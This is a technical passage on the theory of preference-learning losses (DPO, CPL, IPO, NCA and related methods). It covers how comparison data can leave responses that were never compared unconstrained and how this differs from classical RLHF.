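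The evidence that people judge by regret is mixed. Hejna and colleagues compared CPL with a method that fits a reward and then runs reinforcement learning, using simulated walking and hopping robots and 100 or 500 human preferences per dataset. CPL scored 109 against the other method's 89 on one hopping dataset, but 48 against 72 on one walking dataset. The researchers suspect that the one person who labelled the walking data followed rules planned in advance, which may not match regret.

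### What unlimited data recover

If labels follow the regret model, the policy is flexible enough and the number of preferences is unlimited, then minimising the CPL loss provably recovers $\pi^*$ exactly.

The one-step case shows how the proof works. Set $\alpha = 1$ and let $\hat{A} = \log \hat{\pi}$ be the fitted advantage. The loss is lowest when the fitted probability of every label equals the true one, which for any two actions $a$ and $b$ means

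$$e^{\hat{A}(a)}\, e^{A^*(b)} = e^{A^*(a)}\, e^{\hat{A}(b)}.$$

The exponentials of either advantage sum to one over all actions $a$, so summing both sides over $a$ gives $e^{A^*(b)} = e^{\hat{A}(b)}$. For longer segments, the proof sums over the last action, then the one before it, until it reaches single steps.

The sum runs over every action, so "unlimited" has to mean that every possible pair of segments appears. Hejna and colleagues also prove that with any amount of data, CPL learns the optimal policy for some reward function. But any policy that gives every action a positive probability is optimal for the reward $\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any such policy.

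### Logistic regression on log-probabilities

Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. In CPL, the weights to estimate are the log-probabilities, and each comparison supplies one row of inputs, with $+1$ for the winner and $-1$ for the loser:

| Comparison | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C beats A | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| B beats A | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| C beats B | 0 | −1 | +1 |

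Stacking the rows gives the comparison matrix $X$, and the loss on row $x_i$ is $-\log \sigma(\alpha\, x_i^\top \log \pi)$. The third row equals the first minus the second, so it improves precision but adds no independent equation. The two independent rows and the rule that probabilities sum to one give three equations, enough to determine the three log-probabilities.

The Hessian of the loss is $\alpha^2 X^\top D X$, where the diagonal matrix $D$ holds $\sigma'$ of each margin. When every row of $X$ compares two single responses, $X^\top X$ is the graph Laplacian, because each row contributes one edge of the comparison graph. The classical results on connected graphs and Fiedler values therefore apply to a tabular policy. The loss is convex in the log-probabilities, but it is strictly convex only if $X$ has as many independent rows as columns. In practice, state–action pairs far outnumber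 comparisons, and Hejna and colleagues use the null space of $X$ to show that many policies then minimise the loss.

Longer segments add an ambiguity that single responses don't have. Their rows hold $\gamma^t$ and $-\gamma^t$ for every step, so each label constrains only a sum over steps. Suppose an agent passes through two states and goes left or right in each, with $\gamma = \alpha = 1$, and raters prefer left–left to right–right 90% of the time. A policy that goes left 75% of the time in both states fits this perfectly. So does one that goes left 90% of the time in the first state and 50% in the second, because the odds of going left multiply to 9 in both cases ($3 \times 3 = 9 \times 1$). Raters have seen all four actions, yet the data don't determine how good each one is. Comparing left–left with left–right as well would remove the ambiguity.

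Hejna and colleagues change the loss to favour actions that appear in the data. They multiply the loser's sum by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, which turns the $-1$ in each row into $-\lambda$. The entries no longer sum to zero, so raising both log-probabilities by 1 raises the margin by $\alpha(1-\lambda)$ instead of leaving it unchanged. The preference for these actions comes from $\lambda$, not from the raters.

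DPO uses the same matrix. Its margin is $\beta\, x_i^\top \log \pi_\theta - \beta\, x_i^\top \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the second term is an offset in the statistical sense, a known quantity added to the prediction with no weight to estimate. With reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for A, B and C and $\beta = 1$, the offset for C over A is $\log 2.5 \approx 0.92$. If C beats A 88% of the time, the margin must be about 2, so the fitted policy's log-probability gap between C and A is about 1.08, which gives C odds of about 3 to 1 over A. Without the offset, the gap would be 2 and the odds about 7.4 to 1.

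An offset moves the fitted values but leaves $X$ as it was, so DPO has the same null space as it would without a reference policy. This is easy to miss, since the reference policy comes from a KL penalty and a penalty on the weights would normally pull undetermined ones towards a definite value. An offset has no such pull. (IPO also keeps these rows, but fits the margins by least squares.)

The number of independent rows doesn't always predict which dataset CPL will do better with. On simulated robot-arm tasks, Hejna and colleagues compared a dense dataset, with every pair of 2,500 segments, to a sparse one, with 20,000 segments that each appear in one pair. If each segment is treated as a separate item, the sparse dataset has 10,000 independent rows and the dense one only 2,499, but CPL did better with the dense one. A neural network shares parameters between segments, so it can't set their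 log-probabilities independently, and the loss is generally not convex in those parameters. Drawing on contrastive learning, Hejna and colleagues suggest that a dense dataset contains more informative pairs of good and bad examples.

### Picking the real sample from a set

Michael Gutmann and Aapo Hyvärinen introduced noise contrastive estimation in 2010 for models whose scores are easy to compute but whose normalising constant is not. The method mixes real data with noise from a known distribution and trains a classifier to tell them apart. The best possible classifier's log-odds equal the log of the ratio of the data density to the noise density, plus a known constant that depends on the proportion of noise. Since the noise density is also known, the data density can be calculated from the log-odds.

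Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, study the version needed for language, where the distribution of a label $y$ depends on a context $x$. They compare two forms of the method:

| | Ranking form | Binary form |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's task | Pick the real label from $K+1$ candidates | Decide whether one candidate is real or noise |
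| Adding $c(x)$ to every score in context $x$ | Changes nothing | Changes the loss |
| Normalising constant | May differ between contexts | Must be the same in every context |

In the ranking form with one noise sample, let the candidates be $y$ and $y'$. Either $y$ is real and $y'$ is noise, which has probability proportional to $p(y \mid x)\,p_N(y')$, or the reverse. Comparing these two products gives

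$$P(y \text{ is real}) = \sigma\Big(\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_N(y)} - \log \frac{p(y' \mid x)}{p_N(y')}\Big).$$

This is the DPO formula with $\beta = 1$, the policy in place of $p$, and the reference policy in place of the noise distribution $p_N$. Training on one winner and one loser is therefore the two-candidate case of noise contrastive estimation. In CPL, a candidate's score is its discounted sum of log-probabilities.

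Rankings give the case with more candidates. Suppose a rater ranks C above B above A, and the scores are 2, 1 and 0. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, treats this as picking C from all three, with probability 0.67, and then B from the remaining two, with probability 0.73. The loss for a ranking of $n$ segments with scores $u_1, \dots, u_n$, from best to worst, is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log \frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{n} e^{u_j}}.$$

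Each term is an instance of InfoNCE, a loss widely used to learn representations of images and text. The segment in the numerator is the positive example, and the segments ranked below it are the negatives.

Ma and Collins prove that with unlimited data, the ranking form recovers the correct conditional distribution for any $K \ge 1$. It recovers the scores, and hence the log density ratio, only up to a constant $c(x)$ for each context, the same per-prompt constant that cancels in DPO. Using only one negative makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The proof requires the noise distribution to give every label a positive probability, so that every pair of labels can appear together. Like the theorem for CPL, it assumes full coverage.

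The binary form can converge to the wrong probabilities when the normalising constant differs between contexts. Ma and Collins give an example with two contexts, whose normalising constants are 4 and 6. In the first context the true probabilities of the two labels are 25% and 75%, but the binary form converges to 30% and 70% because it uses a single constant for both contexts. The ranking form recovers the true probabilities in this example.

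### Scoring each response separately

A loss that depends only on relative scores can fall while the winner becomes less likely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the DPO loss approaches its lowest value as the loser's probability goes to zero, whatever happens to the winner's. Noise contrastive alignment (NCA) uses the binary form, which is meant to prevent the winner's probability from falling.

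*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) derives two losses for data in which each response has a numerical reward. InfoNCA, which applies the ranking form, converts the rewards $r_i$ into target probabilities proportional to $e^{r_i/\alpha}$ and fits the policy's implicit rewards to them with a cross-entropy loss. With two responses, as $\alpha$ shrinks to zero, all the target probability goes to the response with the higher reward and the loss becomes DPO. NCA instead classifies one response at a time as coming from the ideal policy or the reference policy.

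For the same rewards of 0, 1 and 2, with $\alpha = \beta = 1$, InfoNCA fits the gaps of 1 between implicit rewards, while NCA fits the values themselves, which are $-1.03$, $-0.03$ and $0.97$. If all three responses are in the data, the two losses have the same optimal policy. However, the theory behind NCA relies on $\beta = 1$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the implicit rewards could take these values only if the probabilities summed to 1.75.

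For a preference pair, the NCA loss is

$$-\log \sigma(\hat{r}_w) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-\hat{r}_w) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-\hat{r}_l),$$

where $\hat{r}_w$ and $\hat{r}_l$ are the implicit rewards of the winner and the loser. Setting the derivative for the winner to zero gives $\sigma(\hat{r}_w) = 2/3$, or $\hat{r}_w = \log 2$. With $\beta = 1$, the winner's probability should therefore double, while the loser's should go to zero. If C beats A and nobody compares B, the optimal probabilities of A, B and C are 0, 0.6 and 0.4. B doubles as well, because the probabilities have to sum to one. If B were two different responses, the loss would fix their total at 0.6 but not how they share it.

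The factor of two comes from estimating the normalising constant from the two responses in the pair, as if they were a fair sample of everything the reference policy might produce. It doesn't measure how good C is, since with four responses and one clear winner the target would be a factor of four. NCA does constrain absolute likelihood, but the level depends on this approximation.

It may still be a useful constraint. Chen and colleagues found that the likelihood of preferred responses fell during DPO training and rose during NCA training. On eight benchmarks of reasoning, coding and mathematics, their larger model averaged 56.3 before preference training, 50.1 after DPO and 57.9 after NCA. Their smaller model averaged 24.5 before preference training, 25.5 after DPO and 35.7 after NCA. They recommend NCA for tasks where the preferred response is often the correct answer, and think DPO may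 be better for tasks such as summarisation, where the preferred response is only the better of two.

### Preference losses as density-ratio estimates

Papers from 2025 and 2026 take the contrastive reading further and treat the ratio itself as the thing to estimate. Suppose winners come from a distribution $p^+$ and losers, independently, from $p^-$. The best implicit reward is then $\log(p^+/p^-)$ plus a constant for each prompt, so the optimal DPO policy is

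$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{p^+(y \mid x)}{p^-(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

*On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (2025) derives DPO this way for losers drawn from the reference policy, and interprets it as imitating the winners. With $\beta = 1$ the imitation is exact, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* infers that one shouldn't expect the trained model to be much better than the chosen responses. But this inference depends on $\beta$. Suppose the winners are A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the losers are drawn from the usual reference policy. The optimal policy gives C a probability of 50% at $\beta = 1$, 77% at $\beta = 0.5$, and more than 99.9% at $\beta = 0.1$.

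One can also solve the formula for the distribution of losers. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) shows that if the winners come from the reference policy, exactly one distribution of losers leads to a given target policy $\pi^*$, and it is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi^*)^\beta$. To reach the policy that is optimal for rewards 0, 1 and 2 with $\beta = 1$, about 78% of the losers would have to be A. The choice of losers therefore shapes the result as much as the choice of winners, which is hard to see from the rows of a regression.

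The ratio reading also explains what the minimum loss measures. For the ranked losses in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026), the minimum is the negative of a divergence between the preferred and rejected distributions, so a low loss indicates that the two are easy to tell apart, not that the preferred responses are good.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) reads the fitted score as a density ratio under the condition that the winning and losing responses are independent given the prompt. In practice, a rater usually sees two responses from the same model and picks one, so the winner and the loser are not independent draws.

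In *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) define a family of losses that match the policy's ratio to the ratio in the labels, with DPO as the logistic member. They overstate what ratios determine when they argue that the ratio identifies the target policy uniquely. The ratios between all responses do identify it, but a dataset supplies only the ratios between responses it compares. Every loss in the family depends on the policy through the same margins, so switching losses cannot shrink the null space.

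The choice of loss still matters in practice. Kim and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogues and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the dataset's preferred responses. With their best loss, which keeps updating the policy on pairs it already ranks correctly, the model won 57.0% of the time, against 48.5% with DPO, and its answers were more varied. They attribute such differences to limited model capacity and imperfect optimisation. Non-unique optima are another possible cause, since training can reach different minimisers under two losses even when both losses have the same set of minimisers.

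*BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extends the family to data with safety labels. It subtracts a penalty $C$ from the reward of every unsafe response, which adds a second offset to the regression, equal to $C$ times the winner's safety label (1 if unsafe) minus $C$ times the loser's. If both responses are unsafe, the penalties cancel. The method drops such pairs, on the grounds that the ideal policy would give both responses almost no probability. This is reasonable, but it shows that relative losses cannot represent both responses being bad.

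Losses that score responses separately can express it. Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, use responses that raters have individually marked as preferred or not, without pairing them or assuming a Bradley–Terry model. They assume that the reference policy is a fixed mixture,

$$\pi_{\text{ref}} = t\,p^+ + (1-t)\,p^-,$$

and prove that the trained policy converges to $p^+$ as the data grow.

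Suppose raters approve 16% of A's appearances, 40% of B's and all of C's, and the overall approval rate is $t = 0.4$. A, B and C make up 20%, 30% and 50% of the approved responses. C is never rejected, so its ratio $p^+/p^-$ is infinite. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) attributes unstable training to such mismatches between $p^+$ and $p^-$, and instead estimates $p^+/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which can never exceed $1/t$. In the example, this ratio is 0.4 for A, 1 for B and 2.5 for C.

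On paired data with $t = 1/2$, their loss is identical to the NCA loss with $\beta = 1$, including the doubling of the winner's probability. This suggests a better interpretation of NCA's factor of two, namely that it is correct if raters would approve half of the reference policy's responses. Higuchi and Suzuki, like Takahashi and colleagues, use one value of $t$ for all prompts, which is doubtful. If raters would approve 90% of responses to an easy prompt, a response can be at most about 1.1 times as common among the approved ones as in the reference policy, but a loss with $t = 0.4$ lets its probability grow by a factor of 2.5.

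## DPO when a response is never compared

In this example, a prompt has three possible responses, a, b and c, the reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and $\beta = 1$. Raters compare a with b four times and prefer a three times, but they never compare c with either.

The reference probabilities of a and b are equal, so they cancel and the margin is simply $m = \log(\pi(a)/\pi(b))$. The DPO loss on the four labels is

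$$-3\log\sigma(m) - \log\sigma(-m),$$

which is smallest when $\sigma(m) = 3/4$, so when a is three times as likely as b. The probability of c appears nowhere in this expression. It comes in only because the three probabilities have to sum to one. If b has probability $t$, then a has $3t$ and c gets whatever remains:

$$\pi_t = (3t,\; t,\; 1-4t), \qquad 0 < t \le \tfrac14.$$

All of these policies reach the lowest possible loss, 2.25 in total, and they behave very differently:

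| $t$ | Probabilities of a, b, c | KL divergence from the reference | Score of c, relative to b, that would make this policy ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 0.54 | Minus infinity |
| 0.20 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.159 | 0.48, 0.16, 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | 0.03, 0.01, 0.96 | 0.91 | 4.56 |

The last column comes from the closed-form solution for the optimal policy. If the true score of c exceeds that of b by $s$, the ideal policy is proportional to $(3, 1, e^s)$, so $t = 1/(4+e^s)$. Each optimum of the DPO loss is therefore the ideal policy for exactly one value of $s$, and the labels provide no evidence about which value is correct. The policy in the bottom row is ideal if c is much better than the other two responses, but it would give users c 96% of the time even though no rater ever judged c.

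Changing $\beta$ or the reference probabilities changes how much more likely a must be than b, but c stays free. With $\beta = 0.5$, for example, a would have to be nine times as likely as b. IPO and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), which Rafailov and colleagues treat together with DPO, also leave c free because neither loss involves it. In their versions, where $m$ is the winner's margin over the loser, IPO penalises each label by $(m-1)^2$ and SLiC by $\max(0, 1-m)$, which is zero once the margin reaches 1. On the same four labels, a is 1.65 times as likely as b under the best IPO policy and 2.72 times as likely under the best SLiC policy.

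### Two ways to settle c

Labels comparing b with c would make the optimum unique, even if nobody compares a with c directly. Suppose raters compare b with c twice and split evenly. The new part of the loss is smallest when b and c are equally likely, which requires $t = 1 - 4t$. This gives $t = 0.2$, so the only optimum is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The policy fits the first four labels as well as before, because the gap between a and b and the gap between b and c can vary independently.

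In ranking theory terms, c was its own connected component of the comparison graph until the two new labels connected it to the rest.

Without new labels, one needs some other rule for choosing among the optima. An obvious one is to take the optimum closest to the reference policy in KL divergence. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ over $t$ gives

$$\frac{1-4t}{t} = 3^{3/4} \approx 2.28,$$

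so $t \approx 0.159$ and the policy is about (0.48, 0.16, 0.36). Adding a KL penalty to the DPO loss and letting its weight shrink to zero would lead to the same policy.

This rule raises c's probability from 0.33 to 0.36. The implicit reward of c then equals the average of the implicit rewards of a and b, weighted by their probabilities under the policy, so the rule in effect treats an unknown response as an average one. Measuring the divergence in the other direction, from the reference to the policy, gives (0.5, 0.17, 0.33), which keeps c at exactly its reference probability. Both seem like sensible defaults, but the choice between them doesn't depend on how good c is.

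### The scaling proof

The same thing happens with any number of responses, as Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, show in an appendix. They consider pairs of responses drawn independently from a sampling distribution $\mu$, with $p(y \succ y')$ as the probability that raters prefer $y$ to $y'$. The derivative of the DPO objective (the negative of the loss) with respect to $\pi(y)$ is

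$$2\beta\, \frac{\mu(y)}{\pi(y)} \sum_{y'} \mu(y')\Big(p(y \succ y') - \sigma\big(m(y,y')\big)\Big),$$

where $m(y,y')$ is the margin of $y$ over $y'$.

If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the closed-form policy makes every bracket zero, so it is optimal for any $\mu$. If $\mu(y) = 0$ for some response, the derivative for that response is zero whatever probability the policy assigns it, and its terms in the sums for the other responses are also zero.

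The objective depends on the policy only through ratios of probabilities, so multiplying every sampled response's probability by the same factor $\alpha$ doesn't change it. An optimal policy therefore stays optimal if we multiply the probabilities of the sampled responses by some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and divide the remaining probability among the unsampled ones in any way. Since $\alpha$ can be arbitrarily small, some optimal policies almost never produce a sampled response. In the example, $\alpha = 0.05$ turns (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) into (0.03, 0.01, 0.96).

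A lemma in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* uses the same construction but also allows factors above one, up to the point where the compared responses take all the probability. Starting from (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), that limit is 1.25. The factor can differ from prompt to prompt, but the lemma applies a single factor to all the compared responses to one prompt, which can miss some optima. If raters compare a with b and d with e but never compare across the two pairs, each pair can have its own factor. Calandriello and colleagues avoid this complication by drawing responses independently, so that any two responses that can be drawn have some chance of being compared.

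### The null-space proof

Rafailov and colleagues reach the same conclusion by adapting a proof by Hejna and colleagues. The proof uses the comparison matrix, which here has one row $(1, -1, 0)$ for each of a's three wins and one row $(-1, 1, 0)$ for b's single win.

Start again from an optimal policy. Add to its log-probabilities a vector $u$ that lies in the null space of the matrix and is nonzero only on compared responses. The loss stays the same, but the probabilities no longer sum to one. To repair the total, add a second vector $v$ that is nonzero only on an uncompared response. This doesn't affect the loss either, because every row has a zero in that position. In the example,

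$$u = (-3.00,\, -3.00,\, 0), \qquad v = (0,\, 0,\, 1.57)$$

again takes (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) to (0.03, 0.01, 0.96).

The two proofs use the same construction, one with probabilities and the other with their logarithms. Adding $\log \alpha$ to a log-probability multiplies the probability by $\alpha$, and $\log 0.05 \approx -3.00$. The vector $v$ assigns the remaining probability to the unsampled response.

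Rafailov and colleagues state two conditions for their result. The first is that every prompt has a response missing from the data, and they rightly call this trivial in practice. The second is that the null space contains a nonzero vector that changes only compared responses. They describe the second as harder to meet and suggest that conflicting preferences can satisfy it.

It always holds, because adding the same constant to every log-probability in a connected group doesn't change any margin. A single label preferring a to b produces the row $(1, -1, 0)$, whose null space already contains $(1, 1, 0)$. The opposite label adds the row $(-1, 1, 0)$, which is the first row times $-1$, so the conflict doesn't change the null space.

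The proof requires conflict because it starts with an optimal policy. By Ford's condition from the ranking theory, an optimal policy with a finite margin exists only if a and b have each won at least once.

The proof requires only that $u$ have at least one negative component, which is not quite enough. If the compared responses form several separate groups, such a $u$ could lower one group and raise another so far that the total probability exceeds one, and then no adjustment to an uncompared response can bring the total back to one. Lowering all the compared responses by the same amount always works.

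Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the result with three responses and one label each way between $y_1$ and $y_2$. They list (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) as policies that minimise the DPO loss, but only the first is a minimiser. The second is a limit of minimisers. At (0, 0, 1), the ratio of $\pi(y_1)$ to $\pi(y_2)$ is zero over zero, so the loss is undefined. As $s$ shrinks to zero, the policies $(s, s, 1-2s)$ and $(s, s^2, 1-s-s^2)$ both approach this point, but the loss stays at its minimum along the first path and goes to infinity along the second. An optimal policy can therefore give the uncompared response any probability below 100%, including 99.99%.

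The responses fall into groups connected by comparisons, with each uncompared response in a group of its own. If the labels within each group satisfy Ford's condition, all optima for a tabular policy give the same relative probabilities within each group, because the loss is strictly convex in the margins. The loss does not constrain how much probability each group gets, so with $K$ groups, $K-1$ numbers remain free. The three-response example has two groups, {a, b} and {c}, and one free number, $t$.

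### Uniqueness when sampling reaches every response

If every response has a positive chance of entering a comparison, the freedom disappears. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen and colleagues prove this by computing how the loss curves. Let $\theta_i$ be the implicit reward of response $i$, and let $v$ be any direction in which to change the implicit rewards. The curvature in that direction is

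$$\sum_{i<j} \mu_i\, \mu_j\, \sigma'(\theta_i - \theta_j)\,(v_i - v_j)^2.$$

This is the weighted graph Laplacian again, with each pair's weight depending on how often sampling produces it. When all the $\mu_i$ are positive, the sum is zero only if $v$ raises every implicit reward by the same amount, which is impossible because the probabilities must sum to one. The loss therefore has no flat direction and at most one minimum. Calandriello and colleagues state this for preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model, and Chen and colleagues prove it for any preference probabilities.

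If $\mu(c) = 0$, both terms that contain $v_c$ vanish, so the direction that changes only c has no curvature. The proof fails in this direction, which corresponds to the free number in the example.

Strict convexity doesn't guarantee that a minimum exists. Chen and colleagues allow preference probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, and if a always beats both b and c, its optimal margin over them is infinite however thorough the sampling. Their uniqueness result therefore also needs Ford's condition, which finite Bradley–Terry scores satisfy automatically. The assumption is stronger than necessary in another respect, because a connected graph is enough.

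The larger problem is that "a positive chance" is a weak condition. A language model normally gives every string of tokens some positive probability, however tiny. If a model generated the responses for a preference dataset, the condition holds for every possible response, even gibberish, and the optimum is unique. But it is the optimum of the loss averaged over the entire sampling distribution, which no one computes. Suppose $\mu(c)$ is one in a million. A dataset of a million pairs will contain c about twice on average, but there is about a 14% chance that it won't contain c at all. In that case, c's probability is as unconstrained as before. The uniqueness theorem doesn't conflict with the proofs of many optima, but those proofs describe developers' situation better because developers train on finite datasets.

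*The Importance of Online Data* proves that DPO can't guarantee any level of performance unless the data covers everything the reference policy might produce, and that IPO can't either, even if the trained policy fits the sampled pairs as well as possible. The paper objects that earlier counterexamples relied on raters who always prefer the same response, which would require infinite differences in reward. This objection doesn't apply to the example with a, b and c, because its labels are noisy and its scores are finite. The policy that gives c 96% of the time has the lowest possible loss, but it can be arbitrarily bad if c's true score is low enough.

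*What Matters in Data for DPO?* points out that the loss does not favour c even if c is good. The probability of c can still rise, just as easily as if c were terrible, because any combined probability that a and b lose must move to other responses.

### A tree with one preference

Training may never reach an optimum that exists in theory. Rafailov and colleagues looked for this behaviour in a toy problem built to help explain why their language models deteriorated during preference training. An agent starts at the root of a tree and twice chooses among three actions, which brings it to one of nine leaves. From any leaf, a third choice among three actions ends the episode, so there are 27 possible trajectories. The set-up resembles text generation, in which each new token is simply appended to the text so far. Unlike with text, one can track the probability of every possible trajectory during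 training.

Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned a recurrent neural network policy on three demonstrations, one along each main branch of the tree. They then trained it on a single preference between two of those demonstrations, using DPO, IPO or SLiC with $\beta$ set to 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5. A tabular policy would have 26 free parameters, and that preference constrains only one of them.

With all three losses, a substantial share of the probability moved to trajectories outside the data and tended to collect on a few of them. Under IPO and SLiC, the probability of the trajectories in the preference pair could fall a long way during training. DPO looked better in one run at $\beta = 0.1$, where the preferred trajectory kept much of its probability, but three more runs with the same settings gave noisy, differing results. The pattern was similar across the values of $\beta$.

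Rafailov and colleagues take the variation between DPO runs as a sign that the DPO loss has many solutions. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. With one label and no conflicting ones, the DPO loss had no finite optimum, so some of the variation may reflect how far each run had got when training stopped. IPO gives a cleaner test because its target margin is finite. Once the policy reaches that margin, the probabilities of both trajectories in the pair can fall without increasing the loss.

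The network also shares parameters between trajectories, so a change meant for the compared pair affects others too. Rafailov and colleagues add that some movement away from the data may be necessary to reach the best policy. This fits the example with a, b and c, where giving c more probability improves the policy if c is the best response. In the tree, though, a single label comparing two other trajectories isn't enough to determine whether the trajectories that gain probability deserve it.

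### Does a separate reward model help?

Some work suggests that the problem comes from DPO's shortcut and that classical RLHF escapes it. Rafailov and colleagues hint at this when they contrast DPO with standard RLHF, where the ambiguity in the reward doesn't act directly on the policy. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) goes further with a theorem about proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that developers have often used for RLHF's second stage. According to the theorem, any policy PPO finds also minimises the DPO loss, but PPO can't find some of the policies that minimise it. The paper warns that DPO can therefore develop a bias towards unseen responses.

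The three-response example shows how much protection the extra stage provides. Fitting the reward minimises the same logistic loss on the same four labels, which sets $r(a) - r(b) = \log 3$ and leaves $r(c)$ undetermined. The reward model still gives c a value, which depends on its initialisation and how it generalises. Given that value, the second stage has a unique solution. If $r(c) = r(b) + s$, the solution is $\pi_t$ with $t = 1/(4+e^s)$, as in the table. As $s$ ranges over the real numbers, $t$ takes every value between 0 and 1/4. The two methods can therefore reach the same policies, except for the one that gives c no probability, which would need $r(c)$ to be minus infinity.

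So the ambiguity remains, but it arises one stage earlier, when the reward model is trained. Lowering both $r(a)$ and $r(b)$ by 4.56 at that stage wouldn't change the model's fit to any label, but it would change the final policy from (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) to (0.03, 0.01, 0.96). *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* also stresses that RLHF and DPO have very different sets of optimal policies. But it assumes a reward function that is already correct for every response, which fixes c's reward before the two methods are compared.

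RLHF does have an advantage when the reference policy gives c little or no probability. Suppose the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. RLHF then yields (0.75, 0.25, 0) whatever finite reward c has, because the KL penalty for producing c is infinite. Every policy $\pi_t$ still minimizes the DPO loss on the four labels, since that loss never evaluates c. This seems to be the kind of case behind the PPO theorem. *The Importance of Online Data* describes its counterexample as one where the DPO policy chooses a response that the RLHF policy never gives.

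Exact zeros are rare in language models, so how much the penalty protects matters more. Suppose the reference probability of c is one in a million and a and b share the rest equally. At $\beta = 1$, the RLHF policy produces c 96% of the time only if the reward model scores c about 16.6 above a, which would be a very large error if c is poor. At $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of about 1.6 is enough. The penalty therefore protects against small errors in the reward of a rare response, and $\beta$ determines how small they must be. Under DPO, a policy that produces c 96% of the time can have the lowest loss at any $\beta$, whatever the reference probability of c.

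Classical RLHF also generates fresh responses during training, so developers may notice c and ask raters about it. DPO can do the same if the pairs come from the current policy instead of a fixed dataset. Calandriello and colleagues prove that, under the Bradley–Terry model, the closed-form RLHF policy is a stationary point of this online version, and they note that a solution for a fixed dataset need not be a solution online. At (0.03, 0.01, 0.96), about 8% of the pairs drawn from the policy would compare c with a or b, so developers would soon learn from raters whether c deserves such a high probability. The opposite error would take much longer to correct. If c is excellent but the policy gives it a probability of 0.001, only about one pair in 500 would compare it with another response.

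## Pairs labelled once: infinite and finite targets

In the example with a, b and c, b won one of its four comparisons with a, and that upset kept the best margin finite. The usual preference dataset has no upsets, because each prompt comes with two responses and one label, and neither response appears in another pair. The loser never wins a comparison, so Ford's condition fails for every pair in the dataset.

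*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* works out the consequence for DPO, assuming a tabular policy and pairs that share no responses. If $m_i$ is the margin of the winner over the loser in pair $i$, the total loss is

$$\sum_i -\log \sigma(m_i).$$

No response belongs to two pairs, so any margin can change without changing the others. Each term keeps falling as its margin grows but never reaches zero. The total therefore approaches its lowest value only if every margin goes to infinity, whatever $\beta$ is.

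An infinite margin means that the loser's probability is zero and the winner's is positive, however small. The paper counts every policy of this kind as a global minimiser, although a network whose probabilities are always positive can only approach such a policy. Suppose a beat b once and nobody compared c. The policies (1, 0, 0), (0.1, 0, 0.9) and (0.001, 0, 0.999) then all have zero loss. The four labels in the earlier example determined that a should be three times as likely as b, but this single label determines only that b should have zero probability.

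$\beta$ does not change the infinite target, but it does change how far the policy must move from the reference to reach a given loss. To bring the loss on a label down to 0.01, the margin has to reach 4.6, so the winner's odds over the loser must grow by a factor of $e^{4.6/\beta}$. That factor is 1.6 at $\beta = 10$, about 100 at $\beta = 1$ and about $10^{20}$ at $\beta = 0.1$. With a large $\beta$, the loss gets close to zero when the policy has barely moved, but moving further still lowers it. $\beta$ therefore limits how fast the policy moves away from the reference, and its effect depends on when training stops. In practice training stops long before infinity, so $\beta$ matters a good deal. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C2-DPO*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with several values of $\beta$ and used fresh samples to estimate its KL divergence from the reference. The larger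 $\beta$ was, the closer the model stayed to its reference.

Infinite margins would be fine if the labels were certain. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) considers a pair in which raters prefer one response 80% of the time. A single label on this pair is wrong one time in five, and when it is wrong, the DPO optimum gives the better response a probability of zero. Collecting three labels would help only partly, because all three agree 52% of the time and the optimal margin is then still infinite.

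Fitting a separate reward model to the same labels would also drive its scores to infinity. Azar and colleagues suggest that classical RLHF suffers less because developers regularise the reward model, leaving it underfitted. Its rewards then stay finite, so the KL penalty can still constrain the policy. This seems right, but it means the protection comes from how developers train the reward model, not from the two-stage method itself.

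Real policies aren't tabular, and a network that had to fit conflicting labels on similar responses could have a finite optimum. The distillation paper argues that the tabular case is still more realistic than it looks, because policies have billions of parameters, many more than a dataset has labels.

### IPO: regression on a fixed target

Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the way DPO values a win. They start from a general objective,

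$$\max_\pi \;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \text{ beats } y')\big)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

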